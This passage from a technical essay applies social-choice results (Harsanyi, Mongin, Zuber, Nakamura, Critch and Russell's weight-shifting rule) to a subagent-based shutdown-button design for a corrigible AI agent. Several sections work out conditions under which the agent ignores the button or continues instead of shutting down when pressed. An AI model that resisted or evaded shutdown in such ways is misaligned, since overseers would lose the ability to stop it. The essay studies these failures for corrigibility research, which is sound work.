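Sen also objected that Harsanyi's weights depend on the utility functions used in the theorem, whereas utilitarians give everyone equal weight from the start. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, answered by looking for a single rule that covers every possible set of utility functions. If the rule's ranking of two options depends only on the members' utilities for those two, the same weights must apply in every case. The weights are guaranteed to be equal only if the rule also treats members symmetrically. The answer also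 assumes a common scale, because doubling u1 without changing its weight would change the ranking.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, tried to close the gap between utility and well-being. They imagined a traditional utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being, and assumed that this ranking can be extended to lotteries while meeting Harsanyi's conditions. If people's well-being varies enough, it follows that the well-being numbers also work as expected utilities. Anyone else who meets the conditions must then maximise a weighted sum of well-being. But Sen's supporters can reject the assumption about lotteries, which fails in the square-root example.

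Greaves defends Harsanyi differently in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, arguing that words such as "well-being" didn't refer to one definite quantity before decision theory. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with her analogy that calling one box "twice the size" of another could refer to its sides, its faces or its volume. On this view, Harsanyi was free to choose expected utility as the measure, and the dispute is largely about words. Greaves concedes that he established only a weighted form of utilitarianism.

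Subagents have no welfare apart from their stipulated utility functions, so little of this dispute applies to them except the problem of choosing weights and scales.

### The same probabilities for everyone

The whole has to add across members and also average across states. These operations fit together because every member uses the same probabilities. If P(s) is now the shared probability of state s, then for two members and any act a

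k1 × Σ P(s) × u1(a(s)) + k2 × Σ P(s) × u2(a(s)) = Σ P(s) × [k1 × u1(a(s)) + k2 × u2(a(s))].

The left side is the weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. The right side is the expected value of a single utility function, the one in square brackets. Getting from the left side to the right requires factoring out P(s).

When members share the same beliefs, they can disagree only because they value the consequences differently, as Ceron and Vergopoulos point out in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences* (2017). Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler consider this too restrictive in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004), since people who all want peace and prosperity can still disagree about how to achieve them.

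The button subagents do not fit Harsanyi's setting because their beliefs differ. Under their counterfactual beliefs, the contract is worth 10 to each, but (10, 10) lies outside the four-sided figure, so no lottery over the four outcomes could give both of them that much. The task subagent assigns probability 1 to the unpressed state and the shutdown subagent assigns it 0, so there is no common probability to factor out.

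## Why different beliefs leave only a dictator

If the subagents don't share a probability, a designer could average their beliefs to get one for the whole, and combine their utilities separately. In the button example, the average probability of a press is 0.5. At that probability, the whole prefers the compromise to the button contract, even though both subagents prefer the contract under their own counterfactual beliefs.

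Averaging can fail like this even when nobody is certain of anything. Metschl, in *Agents in Discord*, adapts an example that Howard Raiffa published in 1968. Alice and Bob must choose between two options, x and y, whose value depends on the state of the world. Alice gives state 1 a probability of 0.2, and Bob gives it 0.7. Their utilities are as follows:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x | Alice 10, Bob 2 | Alice 3, Bob 9 |
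| y | Alice 1, Bob 9 | Alice 6, Bob 2 |

Alice expects a utility of 4.4 from x and 5.0 from y. Bob expects 4.1 from x and 6.9 from y, so both prefer y. Averaging their beliefs gives state 1 a probability of 0.45. Averaging their utilities gives x a value of 6 in both states, and y a value of 5 in state 1 and 4 in state 2. With these averages, x has the higher expected utility, 6 to 4.45.

A better formula might get this case right, but a series of theorems shows that when members differ in both beliefs and goals, with some exceptions, only formulas that copy one member always respect the members' agreements.

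### Three impossibility theorems

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, looked for a general procedure that turns individuals' beliefs and values into beliefs and values for their group. They assumed that the group's beliefs depend only on the individuals' beliefs, and its values only on their values. They also required the group to adopt the individuals' beliefs when everyone has the same ones, and never to choose an option when everyone prefers another. They proved that any such procedure takes the group's beliefs from a single individual.

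A designer could object that these requirements are too strong. The group's beliefs might reasonably depend on its members' goals, and someone building one agent needs to combine only that agent's subagents, not every conceivable group. Later theorems show that negative results hold even without both requirements.

Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish (1989) considered two people whose beliefs and utilities are fixed. Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, credits them with the two-person version of his theorems. Suppose the two people's probabilities differ and their utilities are neither equivalent nor exactly opposite. A whole that maximises expected utility then satisfies weak Pareto only if it copies both the beliefs and the utilities of one of them. It can't satisfy strong Pareto. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1991), in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*,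 found that the conditions for a compromise remain very restrictive even if each person's utilities can vary with the state.

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, covered any number of members. His theorems have these premises:

- Every member ranks acts by subjective expected utility, and so does the whole.
- All their probabilities are *nonatomic*, which means that any event with a positive probability divides into smaller events that also have positive probabilities.
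- The whole satisfies some version of the Pareto principle for the one group of members in question.
- The members' probabilities, their utilities or both are *affinely independent*, which is a precise way of saying that the members are diverse.

Utility functions are affinely independent if none of them is constant or equal to a weighted sum of the others plus a constant. Equivalently, for each member there are two lotteries between which only that member has a preference. The previous section showed that the button subagents meet this condition. Probabilities are independent if no member's probabilities are a weighted combination of the others'. With two members, this means that their beliefs differ.

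Mongin calls a member a *probability dictator* if the whole has the same probabilities as that member, a *utility dictator* if it has equivalent utilities, and an *overall dictator* if it has both. These terms describe a match between the whole and the member, however it came about. The theorems then give different results for the two versions of the Pareto principle:

| What is independent | Weak Pareto | Strong Pareto |
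|---|---|---|
| Members' probabilities | There is a utility dictator | Impossible unless all utilities are equivalent or exactly opposite |
| Members' utilities | There is a probability dictator | Impossible unless all probabilities are the same |
| Both | There is an overall dictator | Impossible |

Pareto indifference alone also allows an inverse dictator, whose goals the whole turns upside down.

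The 1995 theorems require nonatomicity, but "pressed" doesn't divide into smaller events, so the theorems don't apply directly to the button's two positions. *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* extends the same conclusions to a finite number of states by allowing outcomes to be lotteries.

### How the proof works

Mongin's proof starts from the flat surface in Harsanyi's theorem. Acts can now have lotteries as outcomes, so the whole's expected utility must still be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, even though each member uses its own probabilities. But the whole must also have a single probability function and a single utility function of its own.

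Suppose two subagents give a press probabilities p1 and p2, and the whole gives it p0. Measure every utility from the default, so that the default counts as 0 for everyone. For an act that brings about outcome x after a press and the default otherwise, the weighted sum requires

p0 × W(x) = k1 × p1 × u1(x) + k2 × p2 × u2(x).

For an act that brings about x whether or not anyone presses the button, it requires

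W(x) = k1 × u1(x) + k2 × u2(x).

Multiplying this equation by p0 and subtracting the one above it gives

k1 × (p0 − p1) × u1(x) + k2 × (p0 − p2) × u2(x) = 0.

This must hold for every outcome x. In the button example, A stands for k1 × (p0 − p1) and B for k2 × (p0 − p2). The compromise is worth 4 more than the default to each subagent, so 4A + 4B = 0. Continuing is worth 8 more than the default to the task subagent and 2 less to the shutdown subagent, so 8A − 2B = 0. Both equations hold only if A and B are 0, so each subagent must either assign the same probability as the whole or have a weight of zero.

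If p1 and p2 differ, the whole can't share both probabilities, so at least one weight is zero. Strong Pareto requires both weights to be positive, so it can't be satisfied. Weak Pareto allows one weight to be zero. The other subagent then has all the weight, and the whole shares that subagent's probability and has equivalent utilities.

### The button case in three lines

The button subagents' certainty allows a shorter proof that strong Pareto is impossible. This proof applies to the button example and doesn't come from Mongin. Let a be the button contract, "continue if unpressed, shut down if pressed".

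1. The shutdown subagent prefers a to "always continue" and the task subagent is indifferent, so the whole must prefer a. The two plans differ only after a press, so the whole must value shutting down more than continuing.
2. The task subagent prefers a to "always shut down" and the shutdown subagent is indifferent, so the whole must prefer a. The two plans differ only if there is no press, so the whole must value continuing more than shutting down.
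3. No utility function can do both, whatever probability the whole gives to a press.

This is awkward for the shutdown design, because the argument that the subagents will bet *all* their influence on the button depends on strong Pareto. If they do, the agent they make up can't be an expected-utility maximiser with one fixed utility function over the four outcomes.

Weak Pareto is only slightly less restrictive. The table shows how the whole would value the contract and the compromise if it combined one subagent's beliefs with either subagent's utilities. Both subagents prefer the contract, so weak Pareto requires the whole to prefer it too.

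| The whole's beliefs | The whole's utilities | Contract | Compromise | Satisfies weak Pareto? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task subagent's | u1 | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| Shutdown subagent's | u2 | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| Task subagent's | u2 | 0 | 6 | No |
| Shutdown subagent's | u1 | 0 | 6 | No |

Copying one subagent entirely always satisfies weak Pareto, since the copied subagent prefers anything that both prefer. Combining one subagent's beliefs with the other's utilities can work very badly. A whole with the task subagent's beliefs and the shutdown subagent's utilities is certain that nobody will press the button, and wants to shut down. It assigns a value of 10 to a plan to shut down if the button is unpressed and continue if it is pressed, while both subagents value this plan at 0.

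An agent with an overall dictator is not much use as a corrigible agent either. An agent that copies the task subagent values both the contract and "always continue" at 10, so it has no reason to prefer the plan that obeys the button. If the subagents are slightly less certain, with press probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, it values the contract at 9 and "always continue" at 10, so it ignores the button. An agent that copies the shutdown subagent also ignores the button, because it always shuts down.

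### When the members are not independent

Without the premise of affine independence, compromises other than a dictator can exist. In the simplest case, all the members have the same utilities. The whole can then adopt those utilities and average the members' probabilities, and it will satisfy strong Pareto as long as every member's probabilities have positive weight.

A compromise can also exist when subagents differ in both beliefs and goals. Suppose the agent has two more subagents, one certain that the button stays unpressed but maximising u2, and the other certain of a press but maximising u1. The agent can then satisfy strong Pareto without copying any subagent by giving a press a probability of 0.5 and maximising u1 + u2. The value it assigns to any act is half the sum of the four subagents' expected utilities, because multiplying the average of the two beliefs by the sum of the two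 utilities produces all four pairings of a belief with a goal.

This explains what went wrong when the designer averaged the original two subagents. The whole gave weight to four pairings, including two that no subagent held. Adding subagents who hold those two restores the Pareto principle, but both new subagents value the contract at 0, so it no longer has unanimous support. The whole prefers the compromise, by 12 to 10.

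Independence is harder to satisfy with more members. With only two button positions, three subagents can't have independent probabilities, because any subagent's probability of a press is a weighted combination of any two different ones. In the version of the shutdown design with three chances to press, the four subagents' probabilities are independent because each subagent is certain of a different button history, but their utilities aren't independent because subagents 1, 2 and 3 all use u2.

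By Mongin's theorem, weak Pareto then requires a utility dictator but not necessarily a probability dictator. The whole could maximise u2 and give each of the three press times a probability of one third. This compromises between the numbered subagents, but it gives no weight to subagent ∞, the only one that wants the agent to do its job. The alternative is to copy subagent ∞ and ignore the other three. Strong Pareto remains impossible because u1 and u2 are neither equivalent nor opposite.

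### Must the whole maximise expected utility?

The theorems also require the whole to follow the same decision theory as its members. Mongin preferred, with qualifications, to keep this premise and weaken the Pareto principle instead. In his main example, an insurer asks a panel of experts to rank possible versions of a new policy, then forms a ranking from theirs. The insurer is a person, so it seems natural to hold the insurer to the same standard of rationality as the experts.

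This reason is weaker for a machine whose behaviour as a whole is just whatever its subagents agree on. Two negotiators with vetoes don't have to act like one expected-utility maximiser. A designer might still want them to, because an agent that violates Savage's axioms, which are consistency conditions, may make a series of choices that leaves it worse off by its own standards.

However, the three-line proof barely uses expected utility. It assumes only that the whole can compare continuing with shutting down and that it respects *statewise dominance*, which says that if one act's outcome is at least as good as another's in every state, the act is at least as good overall. If the whole ranks continuing at least as high as shutting down, then "always continue" is at least as good as the contract in both states, so the whole can't strictly prefer the contract to it. If the whole ranks shutting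 down at least as high, the same argument applies to "always shut down". At least one of these cases must hold, but strong Pareto requires the whole to strictly prefer the contract to both acts.

A whole could avoid having a dictator by violating statewise dominance. For example, it could sum the subagents' expected utilities, each calculated with that subagent's own beliefs. It would then value the contract at 20 and both "always continue" and "always shut down" at 10. This satisfies strong Pareto, but only because the whole in effect wants different things depending on whether the button is pressed, which is a form of state-dependent utility.

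*Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle* (Zuber 2015) proves a general result for complete, continuous preferences that respect statewise dominance and are consistent with expected utility when the probabilities are known. These conditions allow many ways of dealing with unknown probabilities, including ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones. In a common model of ambiguity aversion, a decision-maker has a set of probability distributions and values each act by its lowest expected utility over the set.

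Suppose the members have diverse utilities, and both they and the whole have preferences of this broad kind. By Zuber's theorem, the whole can satisfy strong Pareto only if all the members maximise expected utility with the same beliefs. Ambiguity aversion therefore makes the problem worse, since ambiguity-averse members can't combine even if they share the same *set* of probabilities. Zuber notes that Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud had found this in 2008 for a smaller class of preferences, and that Mongin and Pivato independently reached a similar general conclusion.

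In the button example, ambiguity can cause trouble even when the subagents have the same beliefs. Suppose both think the probability of a press could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and judge each plan by its worst case. The contract is then worth 3 to each, because the worst case is a probability of 0.7 for the task subagent and 0.3 for the shutdown subagent. Tossing a fair coin to decide between continuing and shutting down is worth 5 to each, so both prefer the coin. But a whole that gives equal weight to u1 and u2 values continuing and shutting down equally, so by statewise dominance it must be indifferent between the contract and the coin.

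Zuber's theorem assumes that every state matters to every member, so it covers subagents with press probabilities such as 0.1 and 0.9. It doesn't cover the original subagents, which ignore one of the button's positions, but the dominance argument above is enough for them.

### Subagents that can withhold judgement

A whole might do better if it didn't have to rank every pair of acts. In a model by the economist Truman Bewley, a decision-maker has one utility function and a set of probability distributions, and considers one act at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set. If one act has higher expected utility under some distributions and lower under others, the decision-maker doesn't rank the two acts.

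Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon applied the Pareto principle to such preferences in 2016. They found that the whole's utilities must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. They also found that the whole may use a probability only if it is in the set of every member with a positive weight. If no probability is in every member's set, at least one member must have a weight of zero.

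Suppose the task subagent considers press probabilities from 0 to 0.2, and the shutdown subagent considers those from 0.8 to 1. These ranges don't overlap, so the whole agent must give one of them zero weight. If the ranges were 0 to 0.6 and 0.4 to 1, both subagents could have positive weights, but they would no longer agree on the contract. Any overlap prevents this agreement, because no shared probability makes both subagents prefer the contract to the compromise.

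The most recent result shows that overlapping sets aren't enough if members find some probabilities more plausible than others. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, gives each member a function c that measures how implausible it finds each probability p. The member considers act f at least as good as act g if, for every p,

(expected utility of f under p) + c(p) ≥ (expected utility of g under p).

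The most plausible probabilities have c(p) = 0. Less plausible ones have a higher c(p), which makes the inequality easier to satisfy, so they are less likely to block the comparison. Bewley's model is the special case in which c(p) is either zero or infinite. The more general preferences can be incomplete and even intransitive.

Nakamura proved that the Pareto principle again makes the whole's utilities a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The whole's implausibility function must be at least as high as each member's function multiplied by that member's weight. The whole must also consider at least one probability most plausible, which means giving it an implausibility of zero. Every member with a positive weight must then give that probability an implausibility of zero as well. If no probability is most plausible to every member, the whole must give at least one member zero weight.

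Even very small differences in belief leave only a dictator. Suppose one subagent has c(p) = 100 × (p − 0.50)² and another has c(p) = 100 × (p − 0.51)². Each gives the other's favourite probability an implausibility of only 0.01, yet they can't both have positive weights. However, Nakamura's proof assumes that utilities have no upper or lower limit, whereas the utilities of the four outcomes in the button example have both.

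These results do not depend on agreements like the one on the bridge, in which opposite beliefs and opposite goals cancel out. Nakamura showed that two weaker conditions lead to the same conclusion. The whole must respect unanimous preferences between certain outcomes, and it must follow each member's preferences about matters that affect only that member, such as the colour of their shirt.

A calculation on the button example shows why this is already too much for an expected-utility maximiser. Let the subagents again give a press probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and consider two lotteries:

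- Lottery L continues with probability 0.6 and otherwise shuts down. It is worth 6 to the task subagent and 4 to the shutdown subagent.
- Lottery M continues with probability 0.4 and otherwise shuts down. It is worth 4 to the task subagent and 6 to the shutdown subagent.

The compromise is worth 6 to each subagent, so only the shutdown subagent cares whether it gets the compromise or L. If it must get one after a press and the other without a press, it wants the compromise after a press, because it thinks a press is likely. A whole that follows this preference must give a press a probability above 0.5. Similarly, only the task subagent cares whether it gets the compromise or M, and it wants the compromise if there is no press. To follow that preference, the whole must give a press a probability below 0.5. The subagents' goals don't conflict in either choice, so ignoring agreements like the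 one on the bridge would not remove the contradiction.

The incomplete preferences in these theorems still include a complete ranking of outcomes that are certain to happen. The whole may be unsure what will happen, but it always knows whether it would rather continue or shut down. The three-line proof would not apply to a whole that could also withhold judgement about its goals. Such a whole could have no preference between continuing and shutting down, and prefer one plan to another only when strong Pareto requires it. In the original button example, it can choose the contract, since no plan is worth more than 10 to either subagent.

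With press probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, however, the shutdown subagent prefers the contract, while the task subagent prefers to continue if the button isn't pressed and compromise if it is. Neither plan is better for both subagents, so the agent needs another rule to choose between them.

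## Keeping unanimity by letting influence shift

The impossibility theorems assume that the agent as a whole has one utility function that stays the same whatever it observes. Without this assumption, an agent can respect every unanimous preference without copying just one subagent, by letting its observations change how much each subagent's goals count. The AI researcher Andrew Critch and his colleagues worked out exactly how each subagent's influence has to shift.

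### Betting a cake

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) describe a robot that divides a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. It can give the whole cake to either of them or half to each. Each owner values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. The robot sees the cake before dividing it.

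Splitting the cake is worth 20 to each owner. The robot could instead give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice values this plan at 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and so does Bob. The plan works like a bet on the colour, and both owners prefer it to splitting.

A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of the owners' utilities can't carry out this bet. If r is the weight on Alice's utility, giving her the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20. Whatever the colour, the robot therefore gives the cake to Alice if r is above 2/3, to Bob if r is below 1/3, and splits it if r is in between.

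The robot can base its choice on the cake's colour only when two options tie. At r = 2/3, for instance, splitting the cake ties with giving it all to Alice. If the robot gave her the whole cake when it was red and split it when it was green, the plan would be worth 29 to Alice but only 18 to Bob. Critch and Russell proved that every fixed weighting leaves at least one owner worse off than the bet does.

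This result is consistent with Harsanyi's theorem, which applies only when everyone uses the same probabilities. If Alice and Bob both thought red and green were equally likely, the bet would be worth 15 to each, and they would rather split the cake.

Critch and Russell compare the plan to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. Neither bettor would base any other decision on the answer, but the person holding the money needs it to determine who won. The robot needs to know the cake's colour for the same reason.

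### The weight-shifting rule

The theorem covers agents that observe and act many times. A *policy* specifies what the agent will do after every possible sequence of observations. Each party has its own utility function and its own beliefs about how the world works. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy is better for every party.

The agent can choose between two policies by tossing a coin at the start. The achievable combinations of expected utilities therefore form a convex set, as they did in the picture for Harsanyi's theorem. The difference is that each party's expected utility now comes from that party's own beliefs. Every policy on the upper edge of the set maximises a weighted sum

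w1 × E1[U1] + w2 × E2[U2],

where E1 is an average that uses party 1's probabilities, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1.

Suppose the agent makes one observation o and then acts. The sum can then be broken down by observation:

Σ [w1 × P1(o) × E1(U1 | o, action) + w2 × P2(o) × E2(U2 | o, action)], summed over all observations o.

The agent can choose a different action for each observation, so it maximises the total by maximising each bracket separately. Once it has seen o, the weight on party 1's expected utility is w1 × P1(o), and the weight on party 2's is w2 × P2(o). When there are several observations, the same argument works backwards from the last one. The agent therefore follows a rule with two parts:

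- It evaluates each party's utility by that party's own beliefs, updated on what the agent has observed.
- It multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability which that party gave to those observations.

The rule uses probabilities of the form P(observations | do(actions)). It treats the agent's past actions as set from outside, so no party gains weight by predicting what the agent would do.

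In the cake example, suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each. If the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives 0.9 and 0.1. Giving the cake to Alice then scores 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3, so Alice gets it. If the cake is green, Bob gets it. The rule produces this bet whenever Alice's starting weight is between 2/11 and 9/11.

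If the parties have the same beliefs, every observation multiplies both weights by the same number, so their ratio never changes and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum. The theorem's converse also holds, so any policy that follows the rule from some pair of starting weights is Pareto-optimal. If both starting weights are positive, the policy also satisfies strong Pareto.

Bayes' rule also updates the probability of a hypothesis by multiplying it by the probability of an observation. Critch and Russell's proof uses this fact. They imagine a hidden coin. With probability w1, it lands so that the world works as party 1 believes and U1 is the right utility function. Otherwise, the world works as party 2 believes and U2 is the right one. A Pareto-optimal agent behaves like an ordinary expected-utility maximiser that is trying to infer how the coin landed.

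Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, points out that shifting influence this way is odd because it makes evidence for Alice's view of the facts count as evidence for her goals, even if neither party sees any connection between the two. He suggests that if a person's mind worked this way, the shift in weights might feel like finding the answer to a moral question.

In Critch's version of the cake story, Alice and Bob agree about the cake and disagree only about whether the robot's sensors will show it with a red or a green tint. The bet works just as well, because its outcome depends on how well each party predicts the agent's inputs, which is not always the same as being right about the world.

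### A robot on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) restated the theorem in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* and tested it in a small simulation. A robot moves over a grid representing a frozen lake. One party wants it to reach goal 1 and believes its moves always succeed. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery, so that each move has a 0.2 chance of taking the robot to an unintended neighbouring square. The researchers computed the robot's policy using a standard approximation method with 331 sample points.

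In one run, every move succeeded. The robot set off towards goal 2, but after eight moves it turned towards goal 1. The first party had given each success a probability of 1 and the second had given it 0.8, so each success multiplied the ratio of the first party's weight to the second's by 1.25, and eight multiplied it by about 6. In another run, the ice was slippery and the first move went astray. The first party had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to 0 and the robot headed for goal 2.

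The researchers also checked whether a losing party would be tempted to end the cooperation. At each point of the two runs, they simulated the rest of the journey 100 times in the world the losing party believed in. When the moves always succeeded, the party that wanted goal 2 expected to do well until the robot turned, when its expectations fell sharply. When the ice was slippery, the party that wanted goal 1 could tell after one move that the robot would never go there.

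Once a subagent loses the bet on the button, it has nothing more to gain from the deal, just like the party that wanted goal 1. The shutdown design therefore needs contracts that the subagents can't break.

Reviewers for the 2018 NIPS conference found the experiment limited, partly because the robot could always see exactly where it was, whereas the theorem also covers agents with incomplete information. One reviewer objected that people often prefer a fair deal to a Pareto-optimal one that favours the other side. The reviewer also noted that the method requires precise knowledge of the parties' beliefs, which people may be unable or unwilling to provide. This is less of a problem for subagents because a designer stipulates their beliefs. Critch told the podcast host Daniel Filan that he doesn't regard the theorem as a recommendation, since a party with inaccurate beliefs keeps losing small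 bets for control of the system.

### Influence as a stake

The AI researcher Abram Demski interprets the rule as a market in which the parties bet their influence. Suppose each party divides its whole weight among the possible observations in proportion to its own probabilities. In the cake example, Alice bets 0.45 on red and 0.05 on green, while Bob bets 0.05 on red and 0.45 on green. If the cake is red, the parties split the entire pot in proportion to their bets on red. Alice ends up with 0.9 and Bob with 0.1, the same as under the weight-shifting rule.

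Betting in these proportions has the same payoffs as the Kelly criterion, which maximises the expected logarithm of a gambler's wealth. It suits someone who gains equally from every doubling of their money, but the value of influence seldom grows that way. Once the robot has seen the cake, Alice gains nothing if her weight rises from 0.7 to 0.9, but loses half a cake if it falls from 0.7 to 0.6. A selfish bettor would ignore small bets and care a great deal about those that might move their weight across a threshold. Demski concluded that the parties must be betting for the good of the group.

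A reply to Demski argued that self-interest is enough to explain the bets. Suppose half a cake is worth s to each owner instead of 20. Both prefer the bet to splitting if s is less than 27. With equal starting weights, the rule also changes its choice at s = 27, because after the robot sees a red cake, the rule compares 0.9 × 30 = 27 with 0.9s + 0.1s = s. The owners only have to prefer the policy as a whole, judged before the robot sees anything, even if they don't want each transfer of influence.

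### Control by button history

In the button example, let the task subagent start with a weight of w and the shutdown subagent with 1 − w, both positive. Each is certain of its own button state, so when the agent sees the button, the weights become:

| Observation | Task subagent | Shutdown subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Unpressed | w × 1 = w | (1 − w) × 0 = 0 |
| Pressed | w × 0 = 0 | (1 − w) × 1 = 1 − w |

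The subagent that assumed the actual button history has all the weight, however small its initial share, and the other has none. The agent therefore carries out the button contract, and Wentworth and Lorell's claim that the subagents bet all their influence on the button is a special case of the theorem. The three-line proof of impossibility doesn't apply, because this agent ranks shutting down above continuing after the button is pressed and below it otherwise.

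When there are several chances to press the button, influence shifts in stages. Suppose there are three chances, and subagents 1, 2 and 3 start with weights of 0.1 each and subagent ∞ with 0.7. If the first chance passes without a press, subagent 1's weight falls to 0. The others all gave this observation a probability of 1, so their weights stay in the same proportions, and subagent ∞'s weight rises to 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If nobody presses the button at the second chance either, it rises to 0.875, and after a third chance without a press it reaches 1. As long as the button isn't pressed, the goal of shutting down has less and less influence over the agent's preparations.

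Only the button and its effects can shift the weights. The subagents agree about everything else, so seeing an operator reach towards the button doesn't change their weights.

No later observation can raise a weight of zero. If the subagents treat the button sensor as perfect, a single false reading would permanently put the wrong one in control. The agent might also see something that every subagent had ruled out, such as a reading that is neither "pressed" nor "unpressed". All the weights would then be zero. Critch and Russell note that the action "can be anything" in this case, so a designer would have to specify what the agent should do.

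### When the subagents are less than certain

The starting weights don't affect the second action if the subagents are certain, but they do if each subagent gives some probability to the button state the other expects. Suppose the task subagent starts with weight w and gives a press probability 0.1, while the shutdown subagent starts with weight 1 − w and gives it probability 0.9. After a press, their weights are 0.1w and 0.9(1 − w). As with fixed weights, the agent shuts down if the task subagent's share of the total weight is below 0.4, continues if it is above 0.6, and compromises in between.

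| Task subagent's starting weight | Its share after a press | What the agent does after a press |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | Shuts down |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | Compromises |
| 0.95 | 0.68 | Continues |

The agent carries out the button contract only if w is between 1/7 and 6/7. If a designer gave the task subagent too much weight, the agent would no longer shut down when told to. The danger shrinks quickly as the subagents become more certain. If each were 99.99% sure of its button state, the agent would still shut down after a press unless w were above about 0.9998.

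An imperfect sensor has the same effect as uncertainty, even if the subagents are sure about the button. If the sensor is wrong 5% of the time, the task subagent gives a reading of "pressed" a probability of 0.05, because it expects occasional sensor errors, while the shutdown subagent gives it 0.95. With w = 0.95, the two subagents have equal weight after such a reading, so the agent compromises instead of shutting down.

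The vetoes in the shutdown design would prevent the worst of these results, because the shutdown subagent would block any plan to continue whether or not the button is pressed. But it would not block a plan to continue if the button is not pressed and compromise if it is, because it still prefers that plan to the default. Critch lists the theorem's lack of vetoes among its limitations, and also notes that a policy can be Pareto-optimal even if it ignores one party completely.

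### What the starting weights do

The agent takes its first action before it sees the button, so the starting weights still apply. Suppose it has two options. The first prepares only for the task and leads to a plan worth 10 to the task subagent and 0 to the shutdown subagent. The second also prepares for an orderly shutdown and leads to a plan worth 7 to the task subagent and 5 to the shutdown subagent. Assume for now that there are no vetoes, since the shutdown subagent would veto the first option.

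Let v = 1 − w be the shutdown subagent's starting weight. The first option scores 10(1 − v) and the second scores 7(1 − v) + 5v. They are equal when 3(1 − v) = 5v, or v = 3/8. Below 3/8 the agent prepares only for the task, and above it the agent also prepares for shutdown.

Multiplying every value of u2 by ten leaves the shutdown subagent's preferences unchanged, but the second option is now worth 7 on u1 and 50 on u2. The two options' scores are equal when 3(1 − v) = 50v, or v = 3/53, which is about 0.06. A designer who gave the shutdown subagent a weight of 0.1 would get an agent that ignored shutdown on the original scale and prepared for it on the new one. The effect of a starting weight therefore depends on the scales of u1 and u2, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

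The weight can also be read as a probability. An agent with equal starting weights makes the same choices as a single decision-maker who thinks a press is as likely as not, and who cares about u1 if the button is unpressed and u2 if it is pressed. Other descriptions fit its behaviour equally well:

| Probability of a press | Utility if unpressed | Utility if pressed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | u1 | u2 |
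| 1/11 | u1 | 10 × u2 |
| 10/11 | u1 | u2 ÷ 10 |

All three decision-makers rank the plans in the same order. In the second row, for example, a plan worth a to the task subagent and b to the shutdown subagent scores (10/11) × a + (1/11) × 10b, which is 10/11 of a + b. The first row gives half of a + b, and the third gives 1/11 of it.

An observer could not tell from the agent's choices whether it expected a press, cared a lot about shutting down or had a shutdown subagent with strong bargaining power. This supports Wentworth's suggestion, in the discussion of *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, that the whole agent's probability of a button press mostly reflects its subagents' relative bargaining power. Even if the operators press the button 30% of the time, the rule does not move this probability towards 0.3. Operators who want to know how likely the agent thinks a press is would have to look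 somewhere other than its choices.

### Utility that depends on the state

Economists call this ambiguity the identification problem for *state-dependent utility*, meaning utility that depends on the state in which an outcome occurs. In a standard example from insurance, a sum of money may have a different value to the policyholder depending on whether they live or die. If utility can vary in this way, each state adds its probability times its utility to the value of an act. Mongin points out that one can double a state's probability relative to the others and halve its utility without changing any preference.

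The agent that shifts its weights has a state-dependent utility function, because it maximises u1 in one button state and u2 in the other. Mongin proved that if the members and the whole may all have such utilities, any positively weighted sum of the members' expected utilities satisfies strong Pareto. He also proved that a whole which respects Pareto indifference must have this additive form. This removes the impossibility, but as Mongin notes, the whole's beliefs can then no longer be inferred from its preferences.

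One way to recover a decision-maker's beliefs is to also ask what they would prefer if the states had certain given probabilities, as the economists Karni, Schmeidler and Vind proposed in 1983. These hypothetical preferences reveal the utilities in each state, and the decision-maker's actual preferences then reveal the probabilities. Mongin doubted that people can make sense of preferences based on probabilities they don't hold. If the decision-maker is a program, its designer can avoid this difficulty by changing the probability and running the program again.

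Much of the impossibility then returns. Mongin considered two members and required the whole to respect their unanimous preferences in both the actual and the hypothetical case. Under strong Pareto, the members and the whole must have either the same probability or equivalent utilities in each state. The button subagents have different probabilities and non-equivalent utilities in both states. Mongin found that compromises are possible with more than two members, unless their utilities are too diverse.

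The weight-shifting agent fails this stricter test. If everyone accepted that a press had a probability of one half, both subagents would prefer the compromise to the button contract, as they did when they shared beliefs. But the whole agent would still value the contract at 10 and the compromise at 6, because it wants to continue whenever the button is unpressed and to shut down whenever it is pressed. It would therefore choose the contract, against both subagents' preferences.

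## Agreement for opposite reasons

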